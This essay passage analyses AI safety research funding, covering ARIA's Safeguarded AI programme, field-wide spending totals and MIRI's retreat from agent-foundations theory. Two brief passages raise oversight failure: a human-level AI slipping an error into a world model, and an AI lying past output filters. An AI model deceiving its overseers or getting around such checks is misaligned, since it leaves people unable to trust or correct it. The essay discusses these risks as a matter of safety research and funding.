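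Scale was the most familiar objection. The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years to verify, according to ARIA, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million-line program would take 2,900 person-years. Dalrymple answered that AI could do the difficult work of finding proofs, because checking them is easy. He also hoped to avoid proving much about the largest networks. If a simple backup controller can always rescue the system, the proof can deal mainly with the backup and the moment of switching to it.

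ARIA later weakened its demands for the machine-learning part of the programme. In a revised thesis, it said it would also consider risk estimates that become correct only in the limit, if developers had tested them against an adversary. In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers had criticised MIRI's *Inductive Coherence* for a similar weakness.

Sceptics on the forums had a more basic worry about plans that divide the work among several AI systems. They argued that weak systems could not do the hard parts, and that any system strong enough to do them would raise the whole alignment problem again. Dalrymple limited the AIs that helped write world models to roughly human ability and wanted people to audit every change they made. Only systems whose work the checker would examine could be much more capable than people. These limits reduce the problem, but an AI of human ability could still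 slip a convenient error into a model with thousands of parts.

### Twenty-two theory projects

ARIA divided the programme into technical areas and opened a separate call for each.

| Part of the programme | Planned funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: a mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5 million for the first year | 22 projects |
| Software platform and user interfaces | £14.2 million | Continuing, with a wider scope |
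| Social and legal questions | £3.4 million | Six projects |
| Machine learning, in one new nonprofit | £18 million | Cancelled in late 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million | Existing projects continue; no second phase |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million | Eight projects by October 2026 |

The figures for the platform and the social questions come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* and its companion notice. The figure for the first applications comes from ARIA itself.

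The theory projects are far from ordinary machine learning. At least nine of ARIA's 22 listed titles refer to category theory or its tools. Category theory is an abstract branch of mathematics useful for studying how small systems combine into larger ones. A researcher can draw the battery, the plants and the weather as boxes joined by wires, prove something about each box, and derive a fact about the whole grid from how the wires connect. If an engineer replaces the battery, only the proofs that involve it need to change. This would help with the objection about scale, because nobody would have to verify the grid all at once. Several other projects concern probability, including work by Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham on certificates for systems that behave randomly.

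Six of the 22 projects had leaders based outside universities, and two of those leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Corfield, were independent researchers. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, by contrast, 23 of the 24 named recipients were academics. ARIA, a government agency, also funded Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents, the closest of the 22 projects to agent foundations.

ARIA's theory call of April 2024 was unusually well suited to work that is hard to explain. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) limited proposals to four pages. Individuals could apply, and decisions were due three months after the call opened. Applicants had to describe a problem whose solution the programme might plausibly need, give several formal criteria for solving it, and compare two or three approaches, but they did not need a complete plan. Proving three properties of a construction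 could count as success. If the problem turned out to be the wrong one, the researcher could change it after talking to the programme director.

The theorist who wants to define trust between an agent and its successor could have met these conditions. She does not yet have the definition, but she can list its requirements, such as avoiding the obstacle created by Löb's theorem and ruling out an agent that puts off its task forever. The difficulty would have been persuading Dalrymple that his language for models and proofs needed her definition, perhaps to describe a controller that replaces itself. He had also warned that he was unlikely to want approaches that conflicted with probabilistic or causal modelling. Her first grant would have ended in September 2025, little more than a year after it began.

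Peers had more influence after the awards. Twice a year, ARIA planned to ask the grantees in confidence how useful they found one another's work. It wanted to approximate each person's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member adds to a team, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. If two results are useless separately but worth £10 million together, each author gets credit for £5 million. This rewards a theorist whose work helps other theorists, even if nobody else can follow it. It could also reward popularity within a small group, though ARIA also asked whether the work excited people outside the programme.

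In the earlier model of noisy scores, a funder whose reviewer judged illegible work with an error of 2 supported only 1.3 per cent of it. A director who has spent five years on a subject might judge illegible work in that subject with an error of 0.5, the same error other reviewers make on experiments, and would then support 13.2 per cent of it. He would still judge proposals outside his subject with the larger error. On this evidence, one person's discretion can overcome a panel's difficulty with theory, but mostly for the kinds of theory that person knows. Category theorists did well because Dalrymple thought their methods could connect the parts of his plan.

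### The change of course

The £18 million for machine learning was the programme's largest single planned award. In June 2025 ARIA invited teams to set up a nonprofit that would train AI systems to write world models and search for proofs. Companies and universities could not host it directly. Applicants could spend up to 10 pages on technical questions and up to 40 on organisational ones, such as how the board would work and how to protect the models from theft. They also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders and had to propose a numerical measure of progress for each technical objective.

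ARIA stopped the competition around its October deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive also agreed. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than Dalrymple had expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund, so a specialised team would add much less. ARIA moved the money to tools that leading models would use.

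A committee that had promised to run a competition would probably have finished it, and might have spent £18 million on a plan its own designer no longer believed in, which is a strong argument for discretion. But the flexibility also hurt applicants, who had been designing organisations and asking donors for pledges. ARIA had given a handful of them money to prepare, but anyone could apply. ARIA also didn't need any outside reviewer to agree with Dalrymple's forecast.

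In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, which would have turned a few of the early studies of grids, supply chains and similar systems into working products. Dalrymple had wanted the gatekeeper to become a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This depended partly on developers keeping the most dangerous systems off the open market, and ARIA concluded that this had not happened. ARIA let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few. One team had already interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

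Dalrymple then chose to become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. The theory and software projects kept the same contracts and objectives. An agenda that depends on one person's judgement could easily collapse when that person leaves. Appointing a close colleague avoided this, but it also meant that no newcomer examined the agenda from scratch.

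Ammann's thesis of May 2026 gives a second reason for the changes. Dalrymple had hoped that rival governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. By his rough calculation, they would have good reason to agree if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted ones. ARIA now considers timely agreement less likely, so Ammann aims to make society, starting with its software, better able to withstand advanced AI.

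### Eight-week sprints

The cybersecurity call opened the same month. ARIA offered £2.5–3.5 million each to "blue teams", which build software for sensitive places such as the edge of a power company's network and prove that it has certain security properties. A separate red team, with a budget of £2–3 million, tries to break in. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams spend six weeks building and proving, followed by one week for the attack and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that anyone can inspect them.

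Attacks on verified software are the best feature of the scheme, because a proof rules out only the failures that somebody thought to specify. If the red team breaks into the software, it has found a gap in the specification or a false assumption about the computer it runs on. The grid's engineers, in the earlier example, would have discovered such a problem only when the storm came.

ARIA's reviewers wanted precise claims, realistic threats and a credible route to wide use. They would not fund projects whose main product was a tool, and they cared more about what a team had built than about conventional prestige. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, on subjects from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. It still accepts applications and reviews them every quarter.

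### A retreat or a response to faster AI

The change looks in some ways like a retreat to easily measured results. In 2024 ARIA told theorists that technical performance metrics would not drive their part of the programme. Two years later it was paying teams to produce a component every eight weeks and have it attacked. Software is also a much more convenient subject than a power grid or an epidemic, because its behaviour is already written in a formal language.

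Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive around this time, was also familiar with the new direction. She had led HACMS, a DARPA programme that built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break that software. The choice of cybersecurity fits the suspicion that funders prefer work resembling their own, although Dalrymple had named a verified firewall as his leading idea while Fisher was still the incoming chief executive.

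But ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning, the field that funders supposedly favour, to mathematical tools. The cancelled organisation would also have reported against numerical targets, while ARIA's theorists kept their contracts. If ARIA had only wanted results that outsiders could judge, it could have kept the machine-learning team and let the category theorists go.

Dalrymple's explanation connects the two accounts. He thought AI would change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and he noted that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure. Mowshowitz had put less emphasis on agent foundations at the Survival and Flourishing Fund for much the same reason. ARIA's change therefore looks mostly like a response to AI progress, though a theorist who needs three years is affected just as she would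 be if the agency had lost patience with her.

Events have supported the forecast about proofs. According to ARIA, ordinary language models had already written verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third, on a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Early in 2026, the developers of the proof checker Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a file always returns the original data. According to Ammann, the AI had no special training in proving theorems. Such training was part of what ARIA had planned to pay for. The winner of the cancelled competition would have been at most a few months into its two years by then, and might have struggled to keep up, at least in searching for proofs.

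The zlib proof partly answers the objection about scale but does little to answer the other two. It covers a single library, and everyone agrees that a file should be unchanged after it is compressed and decompressed. The proof didn't require anyone to model the weather or decide which harms count. It shows that AI can prove a clear statement about software, which is most of what the cybersecurity call needs. It is weak evidence that the original gatekeeper could have run a grid, and even weaker evidence that one could protect humanity from a hostile AI.

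One of ARIA's suggested targets for the new teams comes close to that older ambition. A team would prove that everything an AI system sends out, whether a message or a command to another program, must pass through a fixed series of filters. A red team can spend its week looking for a way round them. ARIA states that the claim covers only the route, not whether the filters are any good. The proof would therefore still hold if the AI told a lie that the filters did not recognise.

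## Where the money went and whether research would have moved anyway

ARIA changed its programme because AI had improved faster than its director expected. The same progress might have drawn the rest of AI safety towards experiments regardless of what funders asked for. Funding totals for the field go back to 2014, but they give little information about which kinds of research the money paid for.

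### Field-wide spending

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives the earliest totals. It adds up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on the risks of superhuman AI, counting money in the year they spent it, and estimates company researchers at about $300,000 each. The later totals in the table add up grants instead.

| Year | Estimated total | What it counts | Main gap |
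|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets, including companies' safety staff | Omits relevant work in ordinary computer science |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast made that February | Omits Yoshua Bengio's new safety work |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Grants by Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund | Omits all other funders |
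| 2024 | $111 million | Grants by eight named funders and programmes, plus a small allowance for others | Omits companies' own staff |
| 2025 | About $566 million | Private funders' giving, including governance | Counts some money twice |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | The same funders' expected giving | Mixes targets with grants already made |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, and those for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the estimates in Manifund's bulletin. The apparent fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 is partly due to changing definitions. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving at $63.6 million, based on its public grants database, while the funder's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year was $168 million. Its giving roughly doubled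 in 2025 by its own figures. Growth has been fast since then, with Coefficient Giving committing $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

None of these totals separates theory from experiments. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* comes closest, but covers only one funder. The analysis, done in a few hours in October 2024, categorized Open Philanthropy's grants mostly from their names and found $28 million of technical grants so far that year. Tests and benchmarks received 68 per cent of that, mainly because of a single call for benchmarks of language models. Funding for everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

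That decline covered interpretability and robustness as well as theory, so one kind of experiment was displacing other experiments, not just theory, in Open Philanthropy's grants. The 2022 figure is more than double Ajeya Cotra's estimate of $25 million for technical work, probably because the analysis puts everything except policy, including training programmes, into one group.

Any breakdown of funding by research type depends heavily on how very large grants are classified. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, the $160 million for Resolution is 16 per cent of it. The funder would appear seriously interested in theory if Resolution were counted as theory, but might appear to have almost no interest in it if Resolution were counted as experimental work.

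### A falling share and a steadier amount

In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, did nearly all AI safety research, and each accounted for roughly half the spending. MIRI was then working mainly on agent foundations, so that subject received close to half the field's money.

By 2016 MIRI's budget had roughly doubled, to $1.75 million, but its share of the total had fallen to 27 per cent. To keep half, MIRI would have had to match the $4.8 million that everyone else spent combined. Its share fell because the Future of Life Institute had started funding academics and companies had started hiring, not because anyone had taken money away from agent foundations. MIRI's agenda remained the largest single research project in the field.

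MIRI's spending kept rising, to a peak of $7.7 million in 2020, but from 2017 it put most of its effort into other research, so its budget after that is not a useful measure of spending on the subject. The best available figure for 2025 is the $1.67 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for theorists other than MIRI. Without adjusting for inflation, that is almost the same as MIRI's budget in 2016, and it is 0.3 per cent of the estimated $566 million total for 2025. Other funders, such as ARIA, paid for some related theory, but even if the true amount was five times as large, the share would be 1.5 per cent.

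The share therefore collapsed mostly because the rest of the field grew. The amount of money probably rose until some point before 2020 and then fell, though nobody has published enough detail about MIRI's budget to say when or by how much. Theorists' salaries depend on the amount, so a falling share need not hurt them directly, but it can hurt them later by leaving few reviewers who know their subject.

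### What companies spent

At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. If each researcher cost $300,000 a year, together they would cost $1.5 million to $1.8 million, about as much as MIRI. Several had moved to these companies from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* points out that such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold without raising their output as much. Spending figures can therefore exaggerate how much research had moved.

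*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* later estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the number of safety staff by their average pay, then doubles the result to cover other costs, so 50 people earning $200,000 each would count as $20 million. The doubling is a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages at MIRI (1.6) and Redwood Research (3.3). Doubling probably understates what companies spend on computing.

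This estimate is lower than the roughly $80 million that the three funders gave in 2023, which suggests that donors were paying for more AI safety work than companies were, although the donors' total includes governance and training. There does not seem to be a more recent estimate of company spending, and the companies have grown so much since then that they may well spend more than donors now.

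Companies also influence researchers they don't employ. In 2024 OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants totalled $9.9 million, more than twice what the Long-Term Future Fund gave to AI safety. The programme's topics included interpretability and training strong models under weaker supervisors. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years, according to Manifund. Like Open Philanthropy's 2021 offer of access to OpenAI's models, the computing power mainly helps people running experiments.

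Corporate support can also disappear quickly. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve alignment within four years, and disbanded it the following year after both its leaders left. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

### Other reasons to turn to experiments

The success of deep learning is the hardest rival explanation to separate from funding, because it influenced both researchers and funders. Once neural networks looked likely to become very powerful, researchers had a reason to study them, and funders had the same reason to ask for that work. If both changed their minds after seeing the same models, grants and research would move together even if neither influenced the other.

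Language models also gave researchers something to test, as Karnofsky argued. If this was the main cause of the shift to experiments, researchers who never apply for grants should have made it too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is consistent with this, since it adopted practical tests while funded by a company. But companies have their own reasons to like measurable results, so the team still had criteria to meet, even if they weren't a foundation's.

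The prospect of a job at Anthropic or OpenAI gives doctoral students another good reason to learn machine learning and run experiments, whoever funds them. Companies also attract some theorists. According to The Logic, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. The institute he is setting up with Coefficient Giving's money will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, but even they will work with people building the most advanced models.

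### MIRI's own reasons

MIRI is the best test of whether theorists stopped because money ran out. In 2017 it began a project to find a new basis for AI systems that would be easier to align and would not depend on the training methods behind modern neural networks. It kept most of this work private. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Nate Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

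MIRI had received about $6.4 million in donations and grants that year. MIRI (2020) called its funding situation "good" in the same newsletter where it summarised the failure.

The failed project was separate from agent foundations, which had been MIRI's main focus since 2013. The new work displaced agent foundations in 2017, the same year that *Logical Induction* won MIRI a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy. The new project also did not move MIRI towards the impressive machine-learning results that Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 might justify renewal, because it was an attempt to do without ordinary machine learning.

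Agent foundations continued at MIRI on a smaller scale. In January 2024, MIRI said the team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but nobody had tried to expand it (MIRI, 2024). MIRI was now prioritizing policy and communications because its leaders expected alignment research to be too slow to prevent human extinction, and because ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI matched general human abilities.

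In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this work would produce significant results in time. MIRI was again not short of money. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves and was spending less than $6 million a year.

MIRI did not carry on with theory even though it had unrestricted grants and full reserves. This is fairly strong evidence that some theory would have declined whatever criteria funders used. But MIRI turned to advocacy instead of experiments, so its history is much better evidence about why theory shrank than about why machine learning grew.

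Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the Agent Foundations team, withdrew their support because they doubted it would deliver results soon enough, but the team's members planned to continue their research independently. From the team's point of view, MIRI's leaders were funders applying a criterion. MIRI considered keeping the team as a separate group with its own restricted funding, as it had done with the forecasting project AI Impacts, but decided against it.

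Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new strategy. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term and wanted more staff doing experiments, along with theory that could support safety standards. A commenter on the January announcement thought the leaders had given up on theory too early. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. If so few people failed while thinking in similar ways, that is weak evidence that no one else could solve the problem.

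Some donors did press MIRI to make its work easier to evaluate. Under a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and for evidence of which projects had succeeded. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation wanted donors who would fund varied, risky experiments without an exhaustive justification of each, and that donors who wanted a specific product should give elsewhere. The employee thought the Agent Foundations team had been an excellent investment at the time, and that the failed research project had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. MIRI was in a position to give this answer, unlike a researcher living from one six-month grant to the next.

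### Which came first

If funders' criteria caused a change in research, the criteria should have changed first. The dates are clear enough to check five cases.

| Change in funding | Change in research or grants | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| The Future of Life Institute funds 37 projects, 2015 | Small technical projects multiply in universities, 2016 | Funding |
| Open Philanthropy names machine-learning results as one way for MIRI to earn renewal, after its 2016 review | MIRI announces a machine-learning agenda, May 2016 | Research |
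| Open Philanthropy opens a call for deep learning only, 2021 | MIRI reports that its alternative to deep learning has largely failed, December 2020 | Research |
| Open Philanthropy issues a call for language-model benchmarks | Tests take 68 per cent of its technical grants, 2024 | Funding |
| Open Philanthropy sets a high bar for theories of agency, February 2025 | MIRI parts with its Agent Foundations team, June 2024 | Research |

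In the two cases where funding came first, academic projects and benchmarks, it paid for the work to expand. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* credits the 2015 grants with triggering the growth in academic projects, and most of the money for academic technical work at the time came through the Future of Life Institute. Without that money, there would probably have been fewer projects, or they would have started later. The evidence on benchmarks is weaker because it shows only what Open Philanthropy funded, and some grantees may already have been planning to build benchmarks.

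The other three cases suggest that the best-known theorists changed course before funders introduced the criteria that might have influenced them. But all three cases involve MIRI, which had more money and independence than any other group of theorists. People can also respond to a funder's opinions before it writes them into a call, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had been doubtful about agent foundations since at least 2016. A student who read their reviews that year might have chosen machine learning before the 2021 call, and she would not appear in the table.

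### Theorists looking for money after 2024

Abram Demski, who had shared a prize for *Embedded Agency*, was one of the researchers who left MIRI in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written a little over a month after he lost his job, he reported that he had applied for grants without success so far. He had opened a Patreon account so that readers could pay him directly, but he did not expect it to become his main income. Funders affected how easily he could continue the work, though they had not caused MIRI to end his job.

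Small amounts of new money for theory have appeared since then. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people. In its first round, the fund awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The Long-Term Future Fund once estimated that a million dollars pays for ten person-years, and at that rate the average grant pays for about two months. ILIAD, which funds foundational alignment research, accepts applications from individuals outside universities but does not publish the size of its grants.

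Researchers can lose a grant for reasons other than their research. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had recommended for John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable. It had already paid him an earlier, faster grant. A count of theorists' grants by year would show the withdrawal as a loss, although the fund gave no sign that it had changed its mind about his work.

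### The missing rejections

No one seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers on whether they changed topic to win a grant, or counted the field's theoretical and empirical papers year by year. Either would help a little, but a survey would miss people who had already left the field, and a count would miss theorists who spent years on an idea that failed.

The larger gap is in the funders' records. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and makes 100 grants, 95 for experiments and five for theory. At least three very different histories could have produced that portfolio.

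| What the funder is like | Applications for experiments | Applications for theory | Success rate for experiments | Success rate for theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers experiments | 500 | 500 | 19% | 1% |
| Treats both alike | 950 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Prefers theory | 980 | 20 | 9.7% | 25% |

The published list of grants would look the same in all three cases, so a long list of funded experiments is not by itself evidence that the funder disliked theory.

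Several funders have published how many applications they rejected. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new programme it houses, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from that round. If most of them were theoretical, the complaint that funders favour experiments would look much stronger, but neither Manifund's published counts nor the Corrigibility Research Fund's are broken down by type of research.

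Coefficient Giving presumably still has the applications from its 2021 and 2025 calls, and could publish the number of each type and their success rates without naming applicants. Success rates would not show whether reviewers had misjudged the theoretical proposals. People who knew the subject would have to assess those proposals again. Success rates would also leave out theorists who didn't apply because the wording of a call put them off. To detect that effect, a funder would have to compare the applications it received before and after it changed its criteria.
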